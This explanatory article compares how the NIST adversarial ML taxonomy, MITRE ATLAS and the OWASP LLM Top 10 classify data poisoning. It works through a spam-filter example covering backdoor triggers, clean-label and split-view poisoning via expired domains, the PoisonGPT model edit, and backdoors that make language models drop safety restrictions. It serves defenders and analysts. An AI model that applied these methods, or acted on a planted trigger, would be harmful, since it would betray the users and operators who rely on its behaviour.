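# How NIST, MITRE ATLAS and OWASP classify data poisoning

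## What are the three frameworks, and what is data poisoning?

Data poisoning is tampering with an AI model's training data to change how the model behaves. It is one of the older attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

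Security teams can use three public documents to name and classify such attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy, the report by Vassilev and colleagues. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, publishes a knowledge base called ATLAS. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications. LLMs are large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The three documents differ in what they count as poisoning, and they list the same attack under different headings.

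### A poisoned spam filter

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 1,000 labeled messages, half spam and half legitimate. For each word, the filter counts how many spam and legitimate messages contain it and treats the ratio as evidence. It then multiplies the ratios for all the words in a new message. "Invoice" appears in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages, so it counts ten to one in favor of a message being legitimate.

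Now suppose an attacker alters 100 of the spam messages by adding a long list of ordinary office words to each. "Invoice" then appears in about 105 spam messages and the same 50 legitimate ones, so it counts two to one toward spam. The same happens to "meeting", "attached" and a few hundred other words. Customers' mail lands in the junk folder, and within a week somebody switches the filter off. This is availability poisoning, which is meant to degrade a model's performance in general. Vassilev and colleagues describe the 2008 attack similarly, as spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, which raised the share of legitimate messages that the filter marked as spam. The attackers in that work knew the training algorithm, the training data and the model, which is a strong assumption about a real spammer.

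Another attacker wants to hurt one supplier, Marlow Paper. The training set holds eight messages from Marlow, all labeled legitimate, and the attacker changes those labels to spam. Marlow's next quote goes to the junk folder. The filter's overall accuracy hardly changes, because the other 992 examples are unaltered. This is targeted poisoning, which is meant to change the model's output on a few chosen inputs.

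A spammer who wants a private way past the filter could instead pick three rare words, such as "quoin", "heliotrope" and "marzipan", that each occur in one spam message and no legitimate ones, and add all three to 30 legitimate messages. Each word then counts 30 to 1 in favor of a message being legitimate. Together they count 30 × 30 × 30, or 27,000 to 1, which is enough to outweigh many words like "lottery" and "prize". His spam gets through whenever it contains all three words. The filter works as before on all other mail, so testing it on ordinary messages would not reveal the attack.

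That is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The spammer has to plant the words in the training data and later include them in the spam he sends. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that need control over both the training data and the data that the finished model receives.

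Of these attackers, only the one who targeted Marlow Paper changed any labels. Spam with office words pasted into it is still spam, and an honest clerk would label it that way. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters examples but does not control their labels. It merits a separate name because attackers can often submit data that someone else labels. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as an example. Anyone can submit a file to the platforms that collect suspicious programs, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine its label.

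An attacker who can't change labels tends to need more alterations. To bury Marlow's quote, he might write the name "Marlow" into 80 spam messages, making it ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Eight alterations were enough when he could change labels. In the research that Vassilev and colleagues survey, clean-label backdoors also typically need more poisoned examples to work.

The attacks the company should worry about depend on who can reach the data. A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, where, how and why, used to help choose defenses. For the spam filter, the company would start by asking who can get a message into the training set and who can edit the labels. If only two employees can open the label database but any stranger's mail may end up in training, the company should probably worry about clean-label attacks first.

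### Pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval

Suppose the company replaces its filter, which was trained once on one dataset, with a language model that judges each message. Language models are trained in stages and then read more material while in use. The frameworks differ on whether tampering counts as poisoning at each of these points.

The developer has already pre-trained the model, meaning that it learned general patterns from vast amounts of unlabeled text, much of it from the public internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) may need 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, to use computing power most efficiently. No developer can read that much text. Some publishers of training datasets also distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed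 domains and replace their content before the developer downloads it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Here that dataset would be the company's 1,000 messages, and the attackers could try everything they did above again. Developers also fine-tune models on human judgments about which answers are better, often gathered from many people, any of whom might be hostile. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which poisoned judgments planted a trigger that made a model drop its safety restrictions on any request. In model poisoning, an attacker with access to the model itself changes its parameters directly instead of changing the data.

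Retrieval happens after all training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a database for documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. The company might keep a folder of notes on known senders for this purpose. An attacker who rewrites the note on Marlow Paper to say that the firm is a known fraud gets its quote rejected without changing the model's parameters or any training messages. We can call this run-time poisoning, which means tampering with what a deployed model reads while its parameters stay the same.

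Whether the rewritten note is *data* poisoning depends on the definition. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning attacks as interference with a model during its training stage, which excludes the note. They classify attacks through outside documents as indirect prompt injection, which covers manipulation of a model through material it takes in while running. OWASP's definition in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, an entry in the edition before the current one, was broader, covering embedding data as well as pre-training and fine-tuning data. An embedding is a piece of text converted into a list of numbers. Many retrieval systems store their documents as embeddings so that they can search by meaning, so the note on Marlow Paper could well fall under OWASP's definition.

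### The three documents

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its taxonomy as AI 100-2 E2025. The document defines categories, includes a glossary, and discusses defenses and their weak points. Its six authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. They drew on the research literature, conversations with experts and their own studies, and they write for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems.

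The report covers predictive AI, which classifies or predicts, like the spam filter, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker strikes, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control and what the attacker knows. It leaves conventional computer break-ins to other taxonomies. It doesn't recommend how much risk an organization should accept or say which attacks to fix first.

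An earlier version of the report came out in January 2024. NIST released the current version in March 2025 and announced that it had restructured the section on generative AI and added an index of attacks. It replaced the file with a corrected one on April 1, 2025, and in June it noted an error on the page where the index begins, to be fixed in a future revision. The report's official page lists no newer edition.

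MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) as a "living knowledge base" of what attackers do, drawn from real attacks and from demonstrations by security groups and red teams (people who attack a system with permission, to test it). MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks, and calls ATT&CK a common language for defenders (MITRE, 2026). Both catalogs consist of tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim at one step of an attack, such as getting in or avoiding detection. A technique is a method for achieving that aim.

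MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) closely resembles ATT&CK, and 14 of its 16 tactics link to a counterpart there. The two without one are AI Model Access, which covers gaining some kind of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on it. Security analysts who know ATT&CK can therefore learn ATLAS quickly. ATLAS is intended largely for them, along with the people who build and install AI systems. Both groups can use it to assess threats, plan red-team exercises and report attacks of their own. MITRE (2026) also reports work on playbooks that defenders can use to rehearse attacks. The first scenarios included prompt injection against an organization's chatbot.

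ATLAS changes more often than a printed standard would. The edition current in early August 2026 is 2026.07, and its entries have their own dates, some from 2023 and others from May 2026. An entry's wording may change within a few months, so citations should include the edition number.

OWASP is a nonprofit foundation best known for its ranked lists of software security risks. Its GenAI Security Project, an open community with more than 30,000 members, maintains the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The list is for developers, software architects, security teams and the executives in charge of them. Each risk comes with an explanation, attack scenarios and defenses. According to OWASP (2026), hundreds of experts produced the current edition, drawing also on thousands of real incidents.

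Data and model poisoning is fifth on OWASP's list of ten risks, in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Supply chain risks and weaknesses in embeddings have their own entries. The list is for applications built on language models, so it doesn't cover the company's first spam filter, which counted words, though NIST's categories do.

This is the 2026 edition, the third according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The magazine dates it to August 4, while OWASP (2026) lists August 3 on its download page. The press release followed on September 2, so citations of the same text may use any of the three dates.

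None of the three documents is a law. Vassilev and colleagues state that the NIST guidance is voluntary and has no legal force, and MITRE and OWASP are private organizations that cannot make laws. A contract or regulation could still require a company to follow any of the documents.

### One attack under several headings

NIST classifies an attack mainly by which property of the system it violates and what the attacker had to control. The spammer with his three rare words violated integrity, because the filter now gives the answer he wants on the messages he chooses. He needed control of the training data and the incoming mail.

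ATLAS groups an attacker's actions by stage of the attack. MITRE describes poisoning a target model as an example of AI Attack Staging. It also includes poisoned training data among the things an intruder may leave behind under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. The same 30 altered messages can therefore count as either preparation or a foothold, depending on what the spammer does next.

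A developer consults OWASP's list to find out what needs fixing. If the company now uses a language model, the obvious entry is data and model poisoning. If it bought its 1,000 messages from an outside vendor, the developer could reasonably check the entry on supply chain risks too, because part of the fix is to check the vendor.

These answers are compatible. After a burglary, the police record an offense, the insurer records a loss and the locksmith notes a bad lock, and all three can be right. But a document can still misapply its own rules, and a table that equates entries from two frameworks is wrong if they cover different attacks.

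If two security teams count poisoning incidents using different definitions, their totals may not be comparable. For the rewritten note on Marlow Paper, a team using NIST's definition records no poisoning, while a team still using OWASP's 2025 wording may record one incident.

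## How does MITRE ATLAS place poisoning within an attack?

Poisoning a dataset is usually only one step in an attack. The attacker may first have to buy a web domain and wait for somebody to download their data. If they planted a backdoor, they later have to send the model an input that contains the trigger. ATLAS has a separate entry for each of these steps, with Training Data Poisoning covering only the poisoning itself, so an analyst describes a poisoning attack by listing several entries in order.

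### How an entry works

In edition 2026.07 of ATLAS, MITRE links the technique Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020, or T0020 for short) to the tactic Persistence, the aim of keeping a foothold. MITRE also lists the kinds of AI system the technique applies to and grades the evidence for it.

A technique can have more than one tactic, since the same method can serve different aims. MITRE links Evade AI Model (T0015), which covers inputs that a model misjudges, to three tactics. An attacker may fool a face scanner to get into a system (Initial Access), fool a malware detector to stay hidden (Defense Evasion), or cause harm through the wrong answer itself (Impact).

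Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are narrower versions whose identifiers have three extra digits. AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010) has six, which cover hardware, AI software, data, models, container registries (stores of ready-to-run software packages) and the tools that AI agents use. The one for data is T0010.002.

MITRE uses four labels, which it calls platforms, for the kind of system. Predictive AI and Generative AI share their names with NIST's two system types. Agentic AI is for models that use tools and take actions, and Enterprise applies mostly to steps in ordinary computer systems, such as stealing a password.

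MITRE introduced the evidence grades, which it calls "technique maturity", in version 5.0.0 of the ATLAS data (*Updates*, 2025). A technique is Feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI. It is Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

A grade doesn't measure how often attackers use a technique or how much harm it does. A technique's grade also may not apply to its sub-techniques. Manipulate AI Model (T0018) is Realized, but its sub-technique Poison AI Model (T0018.000), which covers changes to a model's parameters, is only Demonstrated. Another sub-technique, Embed Malware (T0018.002), which covers malicious code hidden in a model's file, is Realized. T0018's Realized grade therefore doesn't prove that criminals are altering models' parameters.

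### From an expired domain to a trigger

The spammer with the three rare words needed 30 legitimate training messages that contained "quoin", "heliotrope" and "marzipan". Suppose he can't get mail into the company's own training set but learns that the company will retrain its filter on a public collection of mail. The publisher distributes the collection as a list of web addresses, each with a label. Thirty of the addresses labeled legitimate are on a domain whose owner has stopped paying for it.

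The spammer buys the domain. In ATLAS, this purchase falls under Domains (T0008.002), a sub-technique of Acquire Infrastructure. Its tactic is Resource Development, which covers acquiring resources to use in an attack. MITRE grades the sub-technique Demonstrated and mentions this exact trick in the entry. The entry's only platform is Enterprise, though, so an analyst who filters ATLAS for predictive AI will miss the purchase that started the attack.

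Next he puts messages containing his three words at the 30 addresses, though he has no victim yet. ATLAS classifies this step as Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets (T0115.000), which is also under Resource Development and marked Demonstrated. The entry covers both datasets an attacker makes from scratch and altered versions of real ones, and the attacker may tamper with samples, labels, annotations or metadata. The spammer can change only the samples, because the labels are in the publisher's list.

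The company then downloads the collection, a step that falls under T0010.002, the data branch of AI Supply Chain Compromise. MITRE lists this entry under the Initial Access tactic and grades it Realized. The entry also covers an attacker who changes labels at an outside labeling service, which is one way somebody could have tampered with the eight messages from Marlow Paper. Because it includes data that carries ordinary malware as well, the Realized grade doesn't prove that anybody has corrupted a model's behavior this way.

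When the company trains its filter on the collection, the three words become strong evidence that a message is legitimate. This is T0020, which MITRE marks as Realized. MITRE lists it under the Persistence tactic and notes that the altered behavior may last after the poisoned data is out of reach. If the publisher drops the domain from its list next month, the spammer will still have a foothold, because the filter will treat "quoin" as a sign of a legitimate message until somebody retrains it.

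Persistence is a worse fit for the attacker who pasted office words into spam. He wanted the company to switch off its filter and had no use for a foothold afterwards. Persistence is T0020's only tactic, so an analyst who wants to record the attacker's aim has to add an entry from Impact, the tactic for disruption and damage.

Months later the spammer sends an advertisement that contains all three words. ATLAS classifies adding them as Insert Backdoor Trigger (T0043.004), under AI Attack Staging, and grades it Demonstrated. If the advertisement gets through, the analyst can finish the list with Evade AI Model.

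MITRE arranges the 16 tactics in a row from Reconnaissance to Impact. The spammer's attack moves from left to right through Resource Development (second), Initial Access (third), Persistence (sixth) and AI Attack Staging (thirteenth), while other attacks move back and forth. The grades can't be combined into a grade for the whole attack, because evidence that criminals have poisoned training data doesn't show that they have bought an expired domain, poisoned a dataset through it and then used a trigger.

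### Poisoned models and lost trust

T0018.000, Poison AI Model, covers an attacker who edits a model's parameters directly, trains the model on poisoned data, fine-tunes it further or otherwise interferes with its training. According to MITRE, the change may affect only certain categories, topics or facts, or it may make the model worse in general. The entry is broader than the usual meaning of model poisoning, and it overlaps with T0020 because it includes training on poisoned data.

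One way to tell the two entries apart is by who did the training. If the company trains its filter on the spammer's messages, T0020 fits. If the spammer trains a filter on them himself and offers it to other people, T0018.000 fits better, because he is handing over an altered model. MITRE doesn't state this rule, and careful analysts could easily disagree if, say, a contractor did the training. The choice of entry also affects the tactic. T0018.000 is linked to both AI Attack Staging and Persistence. T0020 isn't linked to AI Attack Staging, even though MITRE's description of that tactic includes poisoning the target model.

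If a spammer uploads his filter to a public model site, the upload also falls under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (T0115.001). This technique belongs to the Resource Development tactic and is graded Realized, meaning attackers have used it in real incidents, while poisoning a model is graded only Demonstrated. The grades probably differ because T0115.001 also covers models whose files run malicious code when opened, even if the model itself classifies correctly.

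Two more entries, both under Impact, cover the damage. Erode Dataset Integrity (T0059), which is marked Demonstrated, covers tampering that makes a dataset less useful or less trusted, so that people waste effort correcting it. If researchers learned of the 30 messages and stopped using the public mail collection, T0059 would apply even if nobody had trained a model on the collection.

Erode AI Model Integrity (T0031), which is Realized, covers a loss of confidence in the model itself. It fits the company that switched off its filter and went back to sorting mail by hand. MITRE applies T0031 to models trained on poisoned data in its own case studies, so analysts can probably do the same, although the entry's literal wording is narrower. There, MITRE describes an attacker who degrades a model's performance with "adversarial data inputs", which sounds like data given to a finished model.

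The tactics and grades below are those of edition 2026.07.

| Entry | Tactic | Maturity | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0008.002 Domains | Resource Development | Demonstrated | Enterprise |
| T0115.000 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | Resource Development | Demonstrated | Predictive, Generative, Agentic |
| T0115.001 Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | Resource Development | Realized | Predictive, Generative, Agentic |
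| T0010.002 AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Initial Access | Realized | Predictive, Generative, Agentic |
| T0020 Training Data Poisoning | Persistence | Realized | Predictive, Generative, Agentic |
| T0018.000 Poison AI Model | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Demonstrated | Predictive, Generative, Agentic |
| T0043.004 Insert Backdoor Trigger | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated | Predictive |
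| T0059 Erode Dataset Integrity | Impact | Demonstrated | Predictive, Generative, Agentic |
| T0031 Erode AI Model Integrity | Impact | Realized | Predictive, Generative, Agentic |

Tampering with retrieved documents, an agent's memory or its tools has entries of its own (T0070, T0071, T0080, T0099 and T0110).

### A poisoned web dataset, step by step

MITRE also uses the entries to code case studies. A case is a chain of steps, and each step has a technique, a single tactic and a short account of what happened. Case AML.CS0025 closely resembles the spammer's attack, except that the people who bought the domains were researchers. MITRE codes it in six steps:

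1. The researchers downloaded a very large dataset that consisted of web addresses (T0002.000, acquiring public datasets, under Resource Development).
2. They found expired domains among the addresses and bought them (T0008.002, Resource Development).
3. An attacker could now create poisoned data to replace the missing items (T0020, Persistence).
4. He could upload it to the domains (T0115.000, Resource Development). The researchers tracked requests to their addresses instead, to show that people were still using the dataset.
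5. Anyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would get the poisoned items (T0059, Impact).
6. Models trained on it would be poisoned too (T0031, Impact).

At the last step, MITRE adds that, according to the researchers, an attacker needs to poison as little as 0.01% of the data. That would be 1,000 items in a dataset of 10 million. MITRE doesn't specify what kind of attack succeeds at that level, and a backdoor could require a quite different percentage than an attack meant to degrade the model in general.

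The case is good evidence that an attacker could have used this route, since the researchers bought the domains and people were requesting the data. The poisoned uploads and their consequences, however, are hypothetical. A reader who skims the list of techniques can easily miss this, because T0020 appears there just as it would if somebody had corrupted a working product.

The coding also has no Initial Access step, although the poison would reach the victim through the download, so an analyst who searches the case studies for T0010.002 won't find this one. T0020 is listed under Persistence, even though it comes before the data is online, when there is no victim and no foothold to keep. Both Impact entries concern lost trust and usefulness, so the coding doesn't distinguish an attacker who wants to ruin the dataset from one who wants a private backdoor.

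In a second case, AML.CS0019, researchers made a model they called PoisonGPT. They downloaded GPT-J-6B, an open language model, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They then used a method called Rank-One Model Editing to change its parameters so that it would name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. MITRE codes this as T0018.000 under AI Attack Staging. The case doesn't include T0020, because the researchers didn't change the training data.

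They then compared the altered model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by 0.1%. MITRE concludes that such a change can be hard to detect. The small difference isn't surprising, since a test on toxic language was unlikely to reveal a false belief about the moon landing. It is still a useful warning to anyone who checks a downloaded model only with a standard benchmark.

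Finally, the researchers uploaded PoisonGPT to Hugging Face under the original model's name with one letter missing (T0115.001). Hugging Face disabled the page after the researchers disclosed the exercise. MITRE adds an Initial Access step because users could have downloaded the model without knowing it was poisoned. That is reasonable, but MITRE codes no such step in the web dataset case, where people could also have downloaded poisoned data. A count of how often poisoning arrives through the supply chain will therefore partly reflect how MITRE coded each case.

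### The revision of July 31, 2026

Analysts who learned these entries before August 2026 may know T0020 by its former name, Poison Training Data. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* has the earlier text, in which an attacker changes data or labels to embed vulnerabilities in the model, and an input with a backdoor trigger later activates them.

Read literally, the old description was mostly about backdoors. The attacker who relabeled Marlow Paper's messages used no trigger, because the supplier's ordinary mail caused the error, and the office-word attacker used none either. An analyst could have filed both attacks under Poison Training Data because the name fitted, but would have had to ignore half of the description.

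MITRE's new text lists targeted errors, biased or unsafe behavior, degraded performance and backdoors as possible results. Both attacks now clearly fit this list, because Marlow Paper's lost quote is a targeted error and the office words degrade performance. MITRE also describes the method more fully, naming fine-tuning alongside training. An attacker may add or remove samples as well as modify them, or manipulate how a developer collects data and feedback.

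MITRE's older version stated that data poisoning may or may not involve changing labels, which explicitly included clean-label poisoning. MITRE has since removed that useful sentence and now lists altered labels as one option among several. Clean-label attacks still fit, but readers have to infer this.

MITRE changed its technique for publishing poisoned data more than it changed T0020. Edition 2026.05 listed it as T0019, Publish Poisoned Datasets (MITRE, 2026). Edition 2026.07 replaces T0019 with T0115, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which dates from July 31 and has sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. In the web dataset case, the step where an attacker uploads his data is now mapped to T0115.000.

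The tactics of T0020 changed too. PromptRiskDB, a website with a copy of the older entry, lists Persistence and Resource Development, while edition 2026.07 lists only Persistence. MITRE may have decided that preparing poisoned data now belongs with T0115, which is under Resource Development. If so, the web dataset case may need review, because the attacker is still preparing at its third step.

MITRE also rewrote the general entry on manipulating models, T0018, and added a sub-technique called Modify Prompt Construction Logic (T0018.003). Some model files include a template that arranges the user's question and the system's instructions before the model receives them. An attacker who alters the template can add hidden instructions without changing the parameters or any training data. The sub-technique applies to generative and agentic AI, and MITRE grades it Demonstrated. The addition makes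 it clearer that a model with unchanged parameters can still count as manipulated under T0018, which already covered changes to a model's architecture and embedded malware.

If a company tags its incidents with ATLAS identifiers, somebody will notice that T0019 no longer leads to an entry. The change to T0020 is easier to miss because the tag still works, though its meaning has widened. If the company recorded three T0020 incidents in the first half of 2026 and six in the second half, the increase might come from more attacks or from analysts applying the broader description.

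The dates in the file don't help much in sorting this out. MITRE says Domains (T0008.002) last changed on May 27, 2026, but the entry refers to T0115.000, which didn't exist until July 31. Somebody must have updated the reference without updating the date. The entry on compromised data in the supply chain (T0010.002) has the opposite problem, since its text still calls T0020 by its old name. An analyst who wants to know exactly what an entry covered should save a copy of its text.

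### Triggers in language models

T0020 applies to predictive, generative and agentic AI, and its listed results include backdoors. T0043.004, the entry for using a backdoor's trigger, applies only to predictive AI. An analyst can therefore record that somebody planted a backdoor in a language model, but the entry for triggering it doesn't officially cover language models.

MITRE probably limits Insert Backdoor Trigger to predictive AI because of its parent technique, even though the research on poisoned human judgments showed that language models can have backdoors too. The parent, Craft Adversarial Data (T0043), covers inputs that an attacker modifies to get the result he wants, with a misclassified image as the main example. MITRE assigns it and all five of its sub-techniques to predictive AI alone. The trigger entry also uses the term "perceptual trigger", which suits a sticker on a road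 sign better than a phrase in a prompt.

The entry suits attacks like case AML.CS0013, in which researchers took image models out of Android apps and added a small network that detects a visual trigger. When the trigger is in the camera's view, the added part bypasses the original model and outputs the answer the researchers chose. MITRE codes the insertion as Modify AI Model Architecture (T0018.001), under Persistence, and putting the trigger in front of the camera as T0043.004. The researchers had to train the network that detects the trigger, but they didn't poison the training data of the apps' models.

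The case also departs from the wording of T0043.004. MITRE writes that attackers use this technique together with Poison AI Model (T0018.000), but here it follows a change to the model's architecture. The platform label for T0043.004 leaves out generative AI, which is hard to defend even by the entry's own wording, because T0018.000 applies to generative AI as well.

The July revision widened the gap a little. The old text of T0020 referred to Insert Backdoor Trigger by name, so an analyst who started with poisoned data would come across it. The new text mentions backdoors "activated by specific inputs" but doesn't refer to that technique. The problem could grow if people ask software about the entries instead of reading them. MITRE is planning an AI agent for ATLAS that will draw on a knowledge graph, a database of entries and the connections between them. If the graph has the same platform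 labels as the data file, a question about triggers in generative AI may well get an incomplete answer.

Other entries fit only partly. Suppose a user types the planted phrase and the language model drops its restrictions. LLM Jailbreak (T0054) describes the result, since it covers getting a model to ignore its safety behavior, whether by prompting or by changing its parameters. But it doesn't indicate that the phrase worked only because somebody had poisoned the training. LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (T0051.000) covers users who misuse a model through what they type, but the planted phrase may be a meaningless string of letters that contains no instruction.

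LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (T0051.002) is the technique most easily misapplied to the triggering of a backdoor. It covers a malicious prompt that the attacker leaves for an AI agent to find, and that a user's action or an event in the victim's system sets off. The attack doesn't require poisoned training data. Removing the prompt ends it, while a backdoor stays in the model until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

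Until MITRE changes the label, the most accurate record of a triggered backdoor in a language model probably lists T0020 for the poisoning, T0043.004 for the trigger (with a note that the platform doesn't match), and T0054 if the result was a jailbreak. An analyst who leaves out T0043.004 because of its label would record the incident as a user bypassing the model's restrictions through prompting alone, and the company might respond by filtering prompts when it should be checking its training data.

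## How do the OWASP lists define and rank poisoning?

OWASP gives developers one entry for the whole risk of poisoning, while ATLAS splits an attack into steps. The entry has appeared in all three editions of the Top 10 for LLM Applications, ranking third in 2023, fourth in 2025 and fifth in 2026. OWASP changed the entry's scope between editions, so the three ranks don't refer to exactly the same risk.

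### From training data to data and models

OWASP's 2023 list included poisoning as LLM03, Training Data Poisoning. *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, a guide from Promptfoo, which makes a tool for testing language models, describes poisoning in that edition as strictly a training risk. According to the guide, OWASP had extended it by 2025 to pre-training, fine-tuning and retrieval from outside sources. This probably overstates the change, because fine-tuning is a form of training and the 2023 entry already covered fine-tuning data.

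The 2025 edition renamed the entry LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning. Its definition covers tampering with pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases.

OWASP names two ways of getting bad data into a training set, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning. In split-view poisoning, people who download a dataset get different content from what its publisher saw, as happened with the spammer's expired domain. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a public page just before somebody takes a scheduled copy of it, so moderators don't have time to undo the edit.

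The entry also warns that a dormant backdoor is hard to find by testing, and calls a model that has one a "sleeper agent".

OWASP also warns that models from shared repositories may carry malware. Developers often save models in a Python format called pickle, and opening a pickle file can run code hidden in it. A company that downloads a spam filter in this format could have its passwords stolen when it opens the file, even if the filter works perfectly. OWASP describes this as a risk "beyond data poisoning" but keeps it in the poisoning entry, so an incident filed under LLM04:2025 doesn't prove that anybody changed how a model behaves.

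The entry's name includes models, but its definition covers only data. Read literally, the definition excludes PoisonGPT, a model whose parameters were edited directly without changing its training data. But OWASP lists the PoisonGPT work among the entry's references, which suggests that it meant to include such edits.

Some of OWASP's examples, however, fall outside its definition of poisoning. One is a user who unknowingly gives the system private information that it later reveals to somebody else. If an employee pastes a customer's bank details into a chatbot and the chatbot's developer trains on the conversation, the company has a privacy problem, but nobody has manipulated data to introduce a flaw. This example fits better under OWASP's separate entry for the disclosure of sensitive information.

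Two of the five attack scenarios also involve prompt injection, which again has its own entry. A malicious prompt that spoils one answer isn't poisoning under the definition, but it could become poisoning if the developer later uses its text for training.

### The 2026 entry and its number

The 2026 edition keeps the name and changes the number to LLM05:2026. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP added several newer risks to existing entries instead of creating new ones, and it added "fine-tuning subversion" to the poisoning entry. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by a company that sells security testing software, uses the same phrase, but neither source explains it. The 2025 definition already covered poisoned fine-tuning data, so the phrase probably refers to something wider, such as an insider using access to the fine-tuning process to remove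 a model's safety behavior.

The rest of the definition seems to have stayed the same. Eric (2026) checked his article on a Taiwanese technology site, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, against OWASP's own PDF. He summarizes the entry as the poisoning of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data, which can plant a backdoor. He adds that poisoning can happen when a RAG system takes in documents and when a model continues to learn after its release. The last case could matter a great deal to the spam company, because if it retrains its filter every night on the messages that customers mark as spam, an attacker may need only a few customer accounts to poison it.

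Poisoning and supply chain risks have changed places relative to each other since 2023, and both have had a different number in every edition.

| Edition | Poisoning | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLM03 | LLM05 |
| 2025 | LLM04 | LLM03 |
| 2026 | LLM05 | LLM04 |

A report tagged "LLM05" with no year could be about the supply chain (2023), improper output handling (2025) or poisoning (2026). OWASP includes the year in its identifiers, and anyone who copies an identifier should keep the year.

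Even people who include the year can get the number wrong. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* has a table that ranks poisoning fourth and the supply chain fifth, but the table contradicts the article's text. The table has improper output handling sixth, although according to the text it dropped to tenth. It also has unbounded consumption (the uncontrolled use of computing resources) last, where it was in 2025, although according to the text it rose four places. Eric, Invicti and SC Media, whose article OWASP helped to produce, all rank the supply chain fourth and poisoning fifth.

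When Eric last checked OWASP's website, on August 12, the main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition and labeled it the latest, although OWASP had put the new edition on another page of the site more than a week earlier. Anyone who looked up poisoning on the main page would have found LLM04:2025.

### Poisoning and the supply chain

The AI supply chain consists of the outside datasets, models, software and services that a company uses to build an AI system. According to SC Media, the Supply Chain entry in the 2026 edition covers third-party models, training data, model files and adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves without retraining all of it. Attackers may poison these components, tamper with them or replace them with malicious versions.

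The two entries overlap, since the Supply Chain entry includes poisoned components. Roughly, Supply Chain is about where a component came from and whether the company had good reason to trust it, while Data and Model Poisoning is about corrupting what a model learns. Eric similarly describes the supply chain risk as somebody swapping a model, adapter, software package or dataset while the company is obtaining, building or updating it. Poisoning can also happen inside the company's own process, with no supplier involved.

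When a stranger's mail enters the company's training set, only the poisoning entry applies, because the company collected the mail itself. The same is true if a dishonest employee changes the labels on Marlow Paper's messages. If the company installs a software library with an ordinary security flaw, only the Supply Chain entry applies, because nobody has tampered with what the model learns.

The expired-domain attack falls under both Supply Chain and poisoning. The company downloaded a public mail collection without checking that its contents hadn't changed since the publisher saw them, which is a supply chain failure. The 30 altered messages then changed the filter's behavior, which is poisoning. A developer who files the attack only under Supply Chain might replace the dataset but forget to retrain the filter, while one who files it only under poisoning might retrain the filter and then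 download next year's collection without checking it.

Malware in a model file is harder to place. The 2025 edition discusses it under poisoning, but Invicti reports that the 2026 Supply Chain entry includes "artifact-trust failure", which seems to mean trusting a model file without checking it. Cyber Security News also puts unsafe file formats under the supply chain. It lists compromised adapters under poisoning, while SC Media lists adapters under the supply chain. People summarizing the same document disagree about where one entry ends and the other begins, and people classifying incidents may well have the same trouble.

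### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

For earlier editions, OWASP had hundreds of practitioners vote on which risks mattered most. For 2026, it also used records of actual incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the project and co-led the new edition, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Using classifiers it had built, the team found 6,639 records with enough detail to sort and excluded the other 1,075, or about 14%.

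The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. ReversingLabs attributes this weighting to the project's leaders and the exact totals to Wilson, while OWASP's press release mentions only "thousands" of incidents. The leaders deliberately gave the data a small share. In a passage that Help Net Security quotes, they call the list a consensus product and argue that "one noisy year of data" shouldn't overturn the judgment of the people who do the work. The incident data could still move an entry when it differed sharply from the vote.

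Invicti identifies two such differences. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten based on the incident record alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. Its final position was two places higher than in 2025.

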